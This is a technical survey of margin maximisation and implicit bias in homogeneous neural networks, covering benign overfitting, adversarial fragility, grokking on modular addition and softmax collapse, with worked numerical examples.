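For some high-dimensional data, gradient flow on a two-layer network provably reaches a KKT point at which the network predicts well. The proofs use the fact that random vectors in high dimensions are almost orthogonal. Two vectors with $d$ independent standard normal entries have squared lengths near $d$, but their inner product is only about $\sqrt d$ in size. When the training inputs are nearly orthogonal in this sense, the KKT conditions almost split into one equation per example.

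### Why every example gets a similar weight

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, studied networks of $m$ leaky ReLU neurons with slope $\alpha$ on negative inputs. Training changes only the incoming weights, so the order is 1. For simplicity, let half the neurons have outgoing weight $1/\sqrt m$ and half $-1/\sqrt m$, and let all $n$ training inputs have the same length $r$. The condition on the data is then

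$$r^2 \;\ge\; \frac{3}{\alpha^3}\, n \max_{i \ne j} |x_i \cdot x_j|.$$

For standard normal inputs and a fixed $\alpha$, this takes a dimension of order $n^2 \ln n$.

By the first KKT condition, a neuron with positive outgoing weight has incoming weights

$$v_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt m} \sum_i \lambda_i y_i s_{ij} x_i,$$

where the slope $s_{ij}$ is 1 if example $i$ activates the neuron and $\alpha$ if not. For a neuron with negative outgoing weight, the sum has the opposite sign. The argument then has four steps:

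1. No multiplier can be very large or very small. A very large $\lambda_i$ would push example $i$'s margin above 1, and the KKT conditions would then require $\lambda_i = 0$. If $\lambda_i$ were very small, the margin would fall below 1, because the other examples contribute too little to make up the difference.
2. Since the multipliers are comparable, each example's own term determines the sign of $v_j \cdot x_i$. Every positive neuron is therefore active on exactly the positive examples, and every negative neuron on exactly the negative ones.
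3. All positive neurons then have the same slopes, and so the same incoming weights $v$. The negative neurons likewise share a vector $u$.
4. The output is $\frac{\sqrt m}{2}\big(\phi(v \cdot x) - \phi(u \cdot x)\big)$, where $\phi$ is the leaky ReLU. Since $\phi$ is strictly increasing, the output has the same sign as $(v - u) \cdot x$. The decision boundary is linear, and $v - u$ is a multiple of $\sum_i \lambda_i y_i x_i$.

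The first step relies on the leaky ReLU's slope never being zero. A plain ReLU can have slope zero, which removes an example from a neuron's sum. Frei and colleagues suspect that the decision boundary of a plain ReLU network need not be linear.

On such data the KKT point is unique and globally optimal for the max-margin problem. Gradient flow always fits the training data eventually, so it reaches this KKT point from any initialisation. The linear boundary differs slightly from the SVM's, but its margin is at least $(1+\alpha)/2$ times the SVM's.

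### Wrong labels that do no harm

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* uses this structure to bound the test error. In one example, the inputs are Gaussian with independent coordinates. The first coordinate has variance $d^\rho$, for some $\rho$ between $\frac12$ and 1, and the others have variance 1. The true label is the sign of the first coordinate, but each observed label is flipped with probability $p$, in both the training and test data.

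Suppose that $p \le 0.49\,\alpha^2$ and that $d$ is at least of order $n^{1/(1-\rho)}$, up to logarithmic factors. With high probability, every KKT point then fits all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and has a test error of at most

$$p + \tilde O\big(d^{(1-2\rho)/2}\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. No classifier can get below $p$, so the overfitting is benign. The number of neurons does not matter.

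A classifier can fit wrong labels and still predict well on new inputs. If we treat all the multipliers as equal, the classifier is $w = \sum_i y_i x_i$. On a training example, $w \cdot x$ includes a term from the example itself, which is about $d$ and favours the example's given label, even if that label is wrong. The first coordinates of the other examples add a signal of order $n d^\rho$ in favour of the true label, and their remaining coordinates add noise of order $\sqrt{nd}$. The classifier fits wrong labels if $d$ is much larger than $n d^\rho$. A new input has no term of its own in the sum, so the classifier predicts its label well if $n d^\rho$ is much larger than $\sqrt{nd}$.

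This example uses $n = 100$ training examples, $\alpha = 0.5$, $\rho = \frac23$ and 10% wrong labels. The limit on wrong labels is $0.49 \times 0.25$, or about 12%, so 10% is allowed. Ignoring constants, the dimension $d$ should be at least $n^3 = 10^6$. The near-orthogonality condition is much stricter, because it requires the squared length, about $d$, to be at least 2,400 times the largest inner product. That inner product is typically about $6.5\,d^{2/3}$, so $d$ must be about $4 \times 10^{12}$. At this dimension, the contributions have the following typical sizes.

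| Contribution to $w \cdot x$ | Size | Label it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The example's own term (training examples only) | $4 \times 10^{12}$ | its training label, right or wrong |
| First coordinates of the other examples | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ | the true label |
| Remaining coordinates of the other examples | $2 \times 10^{7}$ | neither |

The signal is about 800 times the noise, so the classifier disagrees with the true rule on about 0.04% of new inputs. Its test error against the noisy labels is about 10.03%. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it does not give figures like these.

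The factor $\alpha^2$ in the limit on wrong labels looks like a by-product of the proof, which lets the largest multiplier be about $1/\alpha^2$ times the smallest. But once we know which neurons each example activates, its margin works out as

$$\tfrac{1+\alpha^2}{2}\,\lambda_i r^2 + \text{small terms} = 1.$$

The multipliers are therefore nearly equal for every $\alpha$, as they are for the SVM on such data. The rest of the proof then works with up to 49% wrong labels, the same limit it gives for the SVM.

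A second version of the theorem covers inputs in $k$ nearly orthogonal clusters, each with its own true label. If the cluster means have length $\|\mu\|$, the excess error is at most $\exp(-n\|\mu\|^4/(C k^2 d))$ for some constant $C$. The dimension $d$ must still be at least of order $n^2 \ln n$, and also at least of order $n\|\mu\|^2$.

Requirements of this size are common. According to *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension* (2024), earlier proofs of benign overfitting in shallow networks required a dimension of order $n^2 \ln n$ or more. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if these were independent normal noise, the near-orthogonality condition with $\alpha = 0.5$ would usually hold for only two images at a time, and real photographs resemble one another far more than noise does. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so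 the behaviour may extend further, but the theorem does not cover ordinary image classification.

### A linear boundary on a task that is not linear

The linear boundary helps only if the true rule is close to linear. Frei and colleagues give an example where it is not, with four clusters centred at $\pm\mu_1$ and $\pm\mu_2$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are perpendicular and equally long. The clusters at $\pm\mu_1$ have label $+1$ and those at $\pm\mu_2$ have label $-1$. Every linear classifier through the origin misclassifies half of the new examples.

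A two-layer leaky ReLU network can represent the correct rule, but if the dimension is high enough for the training inputs to be nearly orthogonal, gradient flow converges to a network with a linear decision boundary and a test error of 50%. This network is the global optimum of the max-margin problem, so its failure to generalise is not due to a suboptimal KKT point or incomplete training.

The weight matrix in the limit also has rank at most two. Frei and colleagues proved a similar result for finite time using the stable rank, a smooth version of the rank that largely ignores small singular values. For smoothed leaky ReLUs, nearly orthogonal data and small starting weights, the stable rank drops to a constant after one step of gradient descent and stays bounded.

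They also trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 neurons on CIFAR-10, which the theory does not cover. The stable rank never fell below 74 in a million steps with the usual starting weights, but it fell to 3.25 with starting weights 50 times smaller. Training and test accuracy were almost the same in both cases, which is evidence that low rank is not why these networks generalise.

### Accurate but easily fooled

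Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a result for plain two-layer ReLU networks with biases in the first layer and both layers trained. The inputs come from $k$ Gaussian clusters whose means have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly orthogonal. All examples in a cluster have the same label, with no label noise. The individual inputs need not be nearly orthogonal, so there can be more examples than dimensions.

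With at least $k(\ln d)^2$ training examples, every KKT point has a very small test error with high probability, whatever the width of the network. This is close to the fewest examples possible, because no method can learn the label of a cluster it has no examples from. The task is easy, though, because the data can also be separated by a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster means, each multiplied by its label.

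The same KKT points are sensitive to small changes in the input. If each label belongs to at least a fixed fraction of the clusters, a change of length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to flip the prediction on almost every new input. The change is along the sum of the cluster means, each multiplied by its label, and its sign depends on the input's label. The same change works for every KKT point, which matches the common observation that a change that flips one trained network's prediction often flips the predictions of others.

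Much more robust networks exist for these data. Frei and colleagues constructed one with one neuron per cluster, each with incoming weights $4\mu_j/d$, bias $-2$ and the cluster's label as its outgoing weight. The negative bias keeps each neuron inactive on the other clusters. Flipping this network's prediction requires moving the input by more than $\sqrt d/8$.

To see where the difference comes from, suppose that $d = 10{,}000$ and that 100 clusters, half with each label, have exactly orthogonal means and negligible spread. Each input then has length 100 and lies about 141 from the nearest other cluster. The linear classifier $\sum_j y_j \mu_j / d$ outputs $+1$ or $-1$ on every mean. Subtracting 1% of every vector $y_j \mu_j$ from an input labelled $+1$, or adding it to one labelled $-1$, shifts the output by 0.01 in each of the 100 directions. Together these shifts bring the output to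 zero, where the prediction flips. The 100 changes each have length 1 and are perpendicular, so their sum has length only 10. In the robust network, only one neuron is active near each mean, and bringing the output to zero takes a change of length 50.

Although a ReLU network is nonlinear, at a KKT point its positive neurons together have large components in the directions of all the positive clusters, and its negative neurons in the directions of all the negative ones. Because the output on a typical input stays bounded, small shifts along all $k$ directions can again add up to change its sign.

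In this example, the fragile solution has a much larger normalised margin than the robust one. A network with one positive neuron, whose incoming weights are $\sum_{y_j = 1} \mu_j/d$, and one negative neuron built the same way classifies every mean correctly, but a change of length 10 is also enough to make it misclassify them. After balancing each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, this network's normalised margin is about 3.5, while the robust network's is 0.005. The robust network's 100 large biases greatly reduce its margin, because the normalised margin compares the output with the size of the weights. Robustness depends instead on how fast the output changes with the input.

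This is compatible with Lyu and Li's MNIST experiments, in which robustness grew with the margin during training, because they compared different stages of the same run, while Frei and colleagues compare the limit with the best network available. The activation function also matters. Min and Vidal proved, according to Smorodinsky and colleagues, that gradient flow finds robust solutions on clustered data when the network uses polynomial ReLUs.

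### Lower dimensions and missing biases

Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir (2023), in *From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks*, studied the effect of wrong labels when the dimension is lower. In their task the true label is always $+1$, but each training label is $-1$ with probability $p$. They took two-layer ReLU networks that fit all the training labels and measured the *clean error*, the share of new inputs on which the network fails to predict $+1$. Overfitting is benign if the clean error tends to zero, catastrophic if it tends to one half, and *tempered* if it falls in between.

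When inputs are spread evenly over an interval, overfitting is tempered. Given enough training examples, every KKT point has a clean error between a constant times $p^5$ and a constant times $\sqrt p$, regardless of the network's width. The lower bound comes from runs of five neighbouring examples that all have wrong labels, because the network must be negative on at least one of the gaps between them. The upper bound holds because the labels change only about $p$ times the number of examples along the interval, and networks at KKT points are not much more complex than the labels require.

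For local optima of the max-margin problem, the clean error is proportional to $p$. When a wrong label is isolated, the output is $-1$ at that example, $+1$ at its neighbours and linear in between. It crosses zero halfway, so the network misclassifies half of each adjacent gap, as would a rule that copies the label of the nearest training example. More data makes the gaps smaller but also adds more wrong labels, so the clean error does not fall to zero.

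In high dimensions, the same implicit bias leads to benign overfitting. Here the inputs are uniform on a sphere, and the dimension is at least of order $n^2$, up to logarithms. If $p$ is below some constant and the squared norm of the KKT point is within a factor of order $1/\sqrt p$ of the smallest possible, the clean error falls exponentially with the dimension. This happens because positive biases let the network fit the data with the smallest norm. Fitting each correct label separately would take a squared norm proportional to the number of correct labels. With positive biases, the network needs extra weight only for the wrong labels, which are far fewer. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all the training inputs, so the biases determine its predicted label.

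Kornowski and colleagues also proved this for arbitrary KKT points, but only with fixed outgoing weights and under much stronger conditions. With $n$ examples and $m$ neurons, the share of wrong labels must be at most of order $1/m^2$ and the dimension at least of order $n^4 m^4$. For 100 examples and 10 neurons, the required dimension is $10^{12}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

Without biases, margin maximisation no longer guarantees benign overfitting. If the training inputs are exactly orthogonal, some KKT points have a clean error of at least $\frac12 - 2^{-q}$, where $q$ is the number of wrong labels. With ten wrong labels, this bound is 49.9%. The bias-free leaky ReLU networks described above would do no better, since a linear boundary through the origin puts half of the sphere on the wrong side. These networks overfit benignly in the earlier examples because the true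 rule there was close to linear.

To study intermediate dimensions, Kornowski and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 neurons on 500 or 2,000 examples. As the dimension grew relative to the number of examples, the clean error fell gradually from roughly proportional to $p$ to nearly zero. Both kinds of overfitting appeared well outside the range of the theorems. When almost half the labels were wrong, however, the clean error stayed clearly above zero even in the highest dimensions tested. Training the networks further towards their limit, for 100,000 epochs instead of 20,000, made no difference, and changing the number of neurons or adding a third layer had little effect.

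### A bound for stochastic gradient descent without the margin

Homogeneity can also help bound the test loss without using the margin. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) uses *algorithmic stability*, which measures how much the trained network changes when one training example is replaced. If the change is small, the expected loss on new data is close to the training loss.

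For non-convex losses, earlier stability bounds usually required step sizes that shrink like $1/t$, which makes training slow. Larger steps could drive two runs apart too quickly, because each step can multiply the distance between them by $1 + \beta\eta_t$, where $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the loss. But in a homogeneous network, only the direction of the weights affects the predictions, and a step of size $\eta$ acts on the direction like a step of size $\eta\|\theta\|^{L-2}$. If $L > 2$ and the weights shrink during training, the actual steps can be larger. Ma and colleagues allow step sizes of order $t^{(L-4)/2}$, which is $1/\sqrt t$ for $L = 3$.

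The weights shrink because the loss, $\max(0, -y\Phi)$, is zero on every correctly classified example and can be reduced on the others by making the output smaller. Under an exponential-type loss, the weights of a network that fits its data grow instead.

The bound also assumes noisy labels and limits on the slope and curvature of the loss for weights of length 1. In addition, the training loss, measured after rescaling the weights to length 1, must always be at least half the smallest population loss that any weights of length 1 achieve. An interpolator has a training loss of zero, so the bound excludes all the networks to which Lyu and Li's theorem applies.

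The guarantee is also weak at realistic sample sizes. After $T$ steps on $n$ examples, the bound on the gap between test and training loss is proportional to $T^{a/(a+1)}/n$, where $a$ depends on the loss and the step sizes. Ma and colleagues illustrate their assumptions with a simple two-parameter loss function, for which their formula gives $a \approx 34$ at best. With 50,000 examples, the bound is about 0.9 after one pass through the data and about 8 after ten passes. The loss only ranges from 1 to 2.8, so the gap can't exceed 1.8 and the bound after ten passes is uninformative.

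Ma and colleagues show that some lower limit on the training loss is unavoidable, because if the training loss falls below half the best possible population loss, the gap between training and population loss must be at least that amount. Benign overfitting is consistent with this result. The leaky ReLU network in the worked example has zero training error and about 10.03% test error, a gap of about ten percentage points, but hardly any classifier could do better on new data.

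## Modular addition: a task where the margin predicts what the network learns

The theorems on high-dimensional data predict how well a network at a KKT point classifies new inputs. On modular addition, margin maximisation predicts the weights of the individual neurons, which is a more specific prediction.

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. The network takes two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$, where $p$ is a prime, and must predict the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. With $p = 97$, for example, 60 and 50 give 13. There are only $p^2$ possible inputs, and researchers usually train on some of them and test on the rest. Each number enters the network as a vector with a single 1 in that number's position and 0s elsewhere, so nothing in the input shows that 60 is next to 61.

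In 2022, researchers at OpenAI noticed that networks trained on tasks like this one can fit the training data early and generalise only much later, often suddenly. They called this *grokking*. Lyu, Jin and colleagues reproduced it in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023). They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on 40% of the pairs modulo 97, using gradient descent with weight decay. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed near chance. After about ten times as many steps, test accuracy jumped to 100%.

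### Why the largest margin requires cosine waves

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out which networks have the largest margin on this task. Their network has one output for each possible answer $c$:

$$f_c(a,b) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(u_i(a) + v_i(b)\big)^2\, w_i(c).$$

Here $u_i(a)$ and $v_i(b)$ are neuron $i$'s incoming weights for the two numbers, and $w_i(c)$ is its outgoing weight for answer $c$. The neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU, so the network is homogeneous of order 3. With more than two classes, the margin on an example is the output for the correct answer minus the largest other output.

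The norm is the $L_{2,3}$ norm rather than the ordinary length of the weight vector. Computing it means cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector, adding the cubes, and taking the cube root of the sum.

Suppose that the training set contains all $p^2$ pairs and the network has at least $4(p-1)$ neurons. The largest normalised margin is then

$$\gamma^* = \sqrt{\frac{2}{27}} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt p\,(p-1)}.$$

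In every network that reaches it, the weights of each active neuron are cosine waves with a single frequency $k$:

$$u(a) = \lambda\cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi k a}{p} + \alpha\big), \quad v(b) = \lambda\cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi k b}{p} + \beta\big), \quad w(c) = \lambda\cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi k c}{p} + \alpha + \beta\big).$$

Every frequency from 1 to $(p-1)/2$ also occurs in at least one neuron.

Such neurons can add because squaring $u(a) + v(b)$ produces the product $2u(a)v(b)$. Multiplied by $w(c)$, this contains the term

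$$\tfrac12 \lambda^3 \cos\!\big(\tfrac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}\big),$$

which is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The other terms depend on the phases $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and cancel when several neurons of the same frequency have suitable phases. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that transformers trained on modular addition use waves of this kind, but it was unclear why training favoured them.

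The proof finds an upper bound on the margin and then a network that reaches it:

1. The smallest margin is at most the average margin over all pairs. Replacing the largest wrong output with the average of the wrong outputs can only raise this average further. The result is a sum of separate contributions from the neurons, so each neuron can be optimised on its own.
2. If $\hat u$, $\hat v$ and $\hat w$ are the Fourier transforms of a neuron's weights, its contribution is
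$$\frac{2}{(p-1)p^2} \sum_{j \ne 0} \hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j).$$
Different frequencies never multiply one another, and each term is a product of three amplitudes. A neuron that divides its squared length equally between two frequencies therefore contributes at most $2 \times (1/2)^{3/2} \approx 0.71$ times as much as the best neuron with one frequency.
3. The bound is exact if all pairs have the same margin and all wrong answers get the same output. Giving every frequency equal weight achieves this, because the sum of $\cos(2\pi kx/p)$ over all the frequencies is $(p-1)/2$ at $x = 0$ and $-1/2$ at every other $x$.

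Any other max-margin network must reach the same bound, so it can contain only single-frequency neurons. It must also give all wrong answers exactly the same score, which is impossible if a frequency is missing.

The unusual norm matters in the third step. A neuron's output and its term in the norm both grow with the cube of its length, so weight can move between equally good neurons without changing the average margin. Under the ordinary norm, concentrating the weight in a few neurons would increase the average margin, and the construction would no longer match the bound. Since Lyu and Li's theorem concerns the ordinary norm, Morwani and colleagues' result does not describe the limit of plain gradient descent, even for this network.

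### How closely trained networks match

Wei and colleagues' theorem on weak regularisation, which holds for any norm, links margin maximisation to training. The theorem concerns the global minimum of the regularised loss, and there is no proof that gradient descent finds this minimum here, so Morwani and colleagues tested whether it does with $p = 71$ and 500 neurons. They trained for 40,000 steps with an $L_{2,3}$ penalty of $10^{-4}$, and doubled the learning rate ten times to offset the shrinking gradient.

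The normalised margin approached the predicted maximum, which is about 0.00046 for $p = 71$. In almost every neuron, a single frequency accounted for nearly all of the squared amplitude of the incoming weights. A ReLU network trained with the ordinary squared-norm penalty came close to the same pattern, with a single-frequency share of around 0.9. Both networks used all the frequencies about equally often. These results strongly support the claim that training reaches max-margin solutions when the penalty uses the matching norm.

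The theorem is less informative about generalisation, because it covers all $p^2$ pairs and leaves no new ones to predict. Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that works like a lookup table, with two neurons for each pair. These neurons output 1 for the correct answer on their own pair and cancel on every other pair. This network fits the data without concentrating on particular frequencies.

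With the weights of each neuron balanced, a table of $N$ pairs has a normalised margin of $2/(3\sqrt3\,N)$. For all pairs modulo 71, that is about one sixth of $\gamma^*$. But a table needs neurons only for the training pairs, so its margin grows as the training set shrinks, while the wave network has the same margin on every pair. If the training set contains less than about 17% of the pairs, the table has the larger margin, although it predicts nothing about the others. Some other memorising network may have an even larger margin, so the true crossover could be higher. Whether the largest margin goes with the correct rule therefore depends on the fraction of pairs in the training set.

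### An early solution and a late one

Lyu and colleagues attribute the delay in grokking to a change in the implicit bias during training. Their theorem covers smooth homogeneous networks trained by gradient flow with a small weight decay $\lambda$. The initial weights are a large factor $\alpha$ times a fixed vector, chosen so that the network's output starts at zero.

Early on, weight decay shrinks the weights to about $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ times the fixed vector. In a network of order $L$, a small change in the weights' direction changes the output in proportion to $(\alpha e^{-\lambda t})^L$. While this factor is large, a tiny change is enough to fit the data. The network therefore stays close to its tangent kernel and computes the max-margin classifier of that kernel.

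At time

$$t \approx \frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda}$$

the starting weights have shrunk to ordinary size, and the network can no longer fit the data without turning substantially. Lyu and colleagues proved that, for large $\alpha$, the network is still a kernel classifier at 99% of this time, but comes close to the direction of a KKT point of the ordinary max-margin problem at some moment before 101% of it. (Any other percentages on either side of 100% would do.)

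The modular-addition experiment roughly agrees with this, although the theorem doesn't cover its ReLU network. With a step size of 0.002 and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$, decay alone divides the weights by $e$ every 5 million steps, the same order of magnitude as the observed delay. By the formula, starting weights 100 times larger should add about 23 million steps. In the experiments, larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both delayed the jump. Too much weight decay made the training accuracy collapse.

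*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports no such switch in its networks, where most measures of feature learning began to improve early in training. It found no significant evidence that leaving the kernel regime causes grokking, and it also observed grokking in kernel-based models that are not neural networks.

Lyu and colleagues showed that the late solution is not always the better one, using a two-layer diagonal linear network that moves from the SVM solution to the one with the largest sum-norm margin. In one task, the true rule used only 3 of 100,000 input features, and the training set had 256 examples. Ignoring constants, the number of examples needed for good predictions is of order 300,000 for the SVM solution and of order 100 for the sum-norm solution. The late solution should therefore predict better in this task, and the network grokked as expected.

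In the other task, a wide gap separated the two classes along a random direction that involved all the features, which favours the SVM. With 32 training examples, the network first reached 100% accuracy on both training and test data. Much later, test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, which Lyu and colleagues call *misgrokking*. In both tasks the network kept fitting the training data and moved towards a solution of its max-margin problem, so the change in test accuracy depended on whether that margin suited the data.

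Weight decay also makes the switch happen in a feasible time. Without it, the same ReLU network still learned modular addition, but its test accuracy rose gradually between times of about $10^{100}$ and $10^{10{,}000}$. Lyu and colleagues reached these times by increasing the learning rate as the loss fell.

### Where rounding stops training

In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, training without weight decay often ends long before such times. Softmax turns the network's outputs into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. For an example on which the correct output is ahead by $m$, the loss is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is measured against a soft maximum of the other outputs. The loss has the derivative

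$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} - 1$$

with respect to the correct output. Once $e^{-m}$ is small enough, the computer rounds $1 + e^{-m}$ to exactly 1, and both the loss and this derivative become zero. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, named this *softmax collapse*. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, give the values of $m$ at which it begins:

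| Number format | $m$ at collapse | True loss on the example |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 5.5 | 0.004 |
| float32 | 16.6 | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| float64 | 36.7 | $10^{-16}$ |

Many of the limits described earlier are approached only at losses far below any of these. A loss computed in bfloat16 would round to zero before training on a few hundred examples could meet even Lyu and Li's starting condition, though the loss is commonly computed in float32.

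Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When they trained on a large enough share of the pairs, test accuracy rose until collapse set in and then stopped rising, which happened earlier in float32 than in float64. With 40% of the pairs, collapse came before test accuracy improved at all. To check that collapse was the cause, they took a network that was on its way to generalising and set the gradients of the correct outputs to zero by hand, and it also stopped improving.

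Homogeneity leads the network towards collapse, because once it has fitted its data it can keep lowering its loss just by scaling up its weights. Prieto and colleagues call this *naïve loss minimisation*. In their experiments, the updates soon aligned closely with the weights, with a cosine of up to 0.9 in the output layers. Lyu and Li's proof relies on the same alignment, but in finite precision the growing outputs can stop training while the direction of the weights still has to change a lot.

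Their first remedy, StableMax, replaces the exponential $e^x$ in softmax with $x+1$ for $x \ge 0$ and $1/(1-x)$ for $x < 0$. Networks then grokked without weight decay on three standard tasks, including modular addition with 40% of the pairs, while the norm of their weights increased. Grokking therefore doesn't require a falling norm, and it seems not to require an exponential-type loss either. With StableMax the loss falls only as an inverse power of the outputs, so the margin theorems no longer apply. The experiment is therefore good evidence about rounding, but it does little to show that margin maximisation produces the generalising solution.

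The second remedy, ⊥Grad, removes the part of each gradient that points along the weights, leaving only the part that changes their direction. With it, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, without a long period of memorisation first. On modular addition, ⊥Grad was faster than the best weight decay setting. ⊥Grad stops where the gradient is parallel to the weights, which resembles the first KKT condition. But at a moderate norm the easier examples still contribute to the gradient, so such a point need not have the largest margin.

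### Later work on rounding and the norm

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, showed that collapse can make training unstable as well as halt learning. It removes the gradient of the correct output but leaves tiny gradients on the wrong ones, so the gradients no longer sum to zero. The average of the output weights and the average activation of the last hidden layer then drift, each reinforcing the other. Under some simplifying assumptions, both averages grow exponentially, whereas gradient-flow theory predicts logarithmic growth. With Adam, this can end in spikes in the training loss. Computing only the loss in float64 eliminated the spikes.

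On modular division, each spike coincided with a rise in test accuracy, which eventually reached 100%. Barron and colleagues found that spikes can also sharply reduce test accuracy. In a network learning $a^2 + b^2$ modulo 97 without weight decay, accuracy fell from 61% to 23% at a spike under the usual loss. When they rewrote the loss so that it never adds $e^{-m}$ to 1 before computing the gradient, accuracy reached 85%.

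With the corrected loss and AdamW, $m$ levelled off near $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is Adam's small constant. This let Barron and colleagues vary the final $m$ on addition modulo 31. Test accuracy stayed at about 99% or 100% when they raised it from 17.9 to 36.8. This doesn't test the normalised margin, because $m$ is not divided by a power of the norm. But it shows that larger output gaps alone bring no benefit once the network has learned the rule.

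Truong (2026), in *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, separated the effect of the weight norm from that of output size in a small network. With cross-entropy loss and the norm held fixed during training, a 15% larger norm made the network take about 3.4 times as long to generalise. Dividing the outputs by a constant to restore their former size removed 83% of the extra delay for one modulus and 89% for another. With squared loss, the norm had a smaller effect, which output size did not explain. The cross-entropy result fits the theory of homogeneous networks, in which the norm alone does not limit what a network can compute.

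### How special the task is

The proof by Morwani and colleagues depends on symmetry. Every pair of inputs is equivalent to every other, so an average over all pairs gives an exact bound on the smallest margin. They obtained similar results for the parity of a few bits and for composing permutations of up to five objects. These tasks are just as symmetric, and the theorems again use every possible input. Datasets of photographs or text have no comparable symmetry and do not contain every possible input.

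Other accounts also predict cosine waves, which makes the waves weaker evidence for margin maximisation. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces them to competition between frequencies within each neuron. The starting size and phase of each frequency determine which one dominates, and weight decay later removes the rest. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that the waves form only if weight decay exceeds a threshold, but Prieto and colleagues saw similar concentration on a few frequencies in a network trained with StableMax and no weight decay. Margin theory adds predictions of the exact form of the weights and the value of the margin, and the experiments confirmed both under the $L_{2,3}$ penalty.

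The delay depends on details of the set-up. It disappeared when Prieto and colleagues represented each number by 14 random binary digits instead of a vector with a single 1, because the data became harder to memorise. It also depends on having few training pairs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 20% of the pairs modulo 97 and notes that networks trained on larger shares generalise without the delay.

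The remedies for rounding and rescaling help little on ordinary tasks. When Prieto and colleagues trained ResNet18 on photographs, ⊥Grad raised test accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60.0% to 62.7%, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 and slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet. StableMax lowered ImageNet accuracy from 69.3% to 65.9%. Collapse also occurs in language models. Liu and colleagues found a loss of exactly zero on about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each training step of a small GPT model, mostly in predictable phrases such as "example.org". Training continued because the other tokens still had nonzero loss.

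## Networks trained to a chosen margin: does the margin cause generalisation?

In the experiments so far, longer training, stronger weight decay or a different optimiser raised the margin. Any of these could also change test accuracy in some other way, so a causal test has to set the margin directly and keep the rest of training as similar as possible.

### Why a large margin should help

If a network gets every training example right by a wide margin, and small changes to its weights change its output only slightly, then one can round its weights coarsely without changing any training prediction. There are relatively few coarsely rounded networks, so the network behaves as if it came from a small set of functions, for which classical learning theory gives good generalisation guarantees.

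Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, made an argument of this kind precise. Take ReLU networks with $L$ weight matrices and no biases, and $n$ training inputs of length at most $B$. With high probability, every such network and every $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{share of training examples with margin at most } \gamma \;+\; \tilde O\!\left(\frac{B R}{\gamma \sqrt n} + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

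$$R = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^L s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^L (b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The factors have the following meanings:

- $s_i$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$, the most it can stretch a vector. The product of the $s_i$ limits how fast the output can change with the input.
- $b_i$ is the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors in layer $i$. The ratio $b_i/s_i$ is 1 if only one neuron has non-zero weights, and equals the number of neurons if their weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long. One can also measure $b_i$ from a reference matrix fixed before training, such as the identity for a ResNet.
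- $\gamma$ is a margin level that one is free to choose. A higher level shrinks the last term, but more training examples may then fall below it.

Doubling the weights of one layer doubles both $R$ and all the margins, so $R/\gamma$ stays the same. Without $R$, scaling up the weights would make the bound arbitrarily small, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out.

Lyu and Li's theorem divides the margin by $\|\theta\|^L$ instead of $R$. If no layer has more than $W$ neurons, then $R \le \sqrt W\, L^{(3-L)/2}\, \|\theta\|^L$. A large normalised margin in Lyu and Li's sense therefore implies a large one in this bound, up to a factor that depends only on the depth and width.

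Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but when divided by $R$, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. Normalised margins were much larger on MNIST, an easier task, and on CIFAR-100, a harder one, they were similar to those for random labels. These comparisons show only correlation, since a difficult task could lower both the margin and the accuracy without one causing the other.

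### Setting the margin by hand

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, developed a recipe that fixes each part of the normalised margin:

1. Rescale every input to length $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input features. For MNIST images this is 28.
2. Train with the squared loss $\sum_i (\Phi(\theta; x_i) - \alpha_i y_i)^2$. When this loss reaches zero, example $i$ has margin exactly $\alpha_i$. Most experiments use the same target for all examples.
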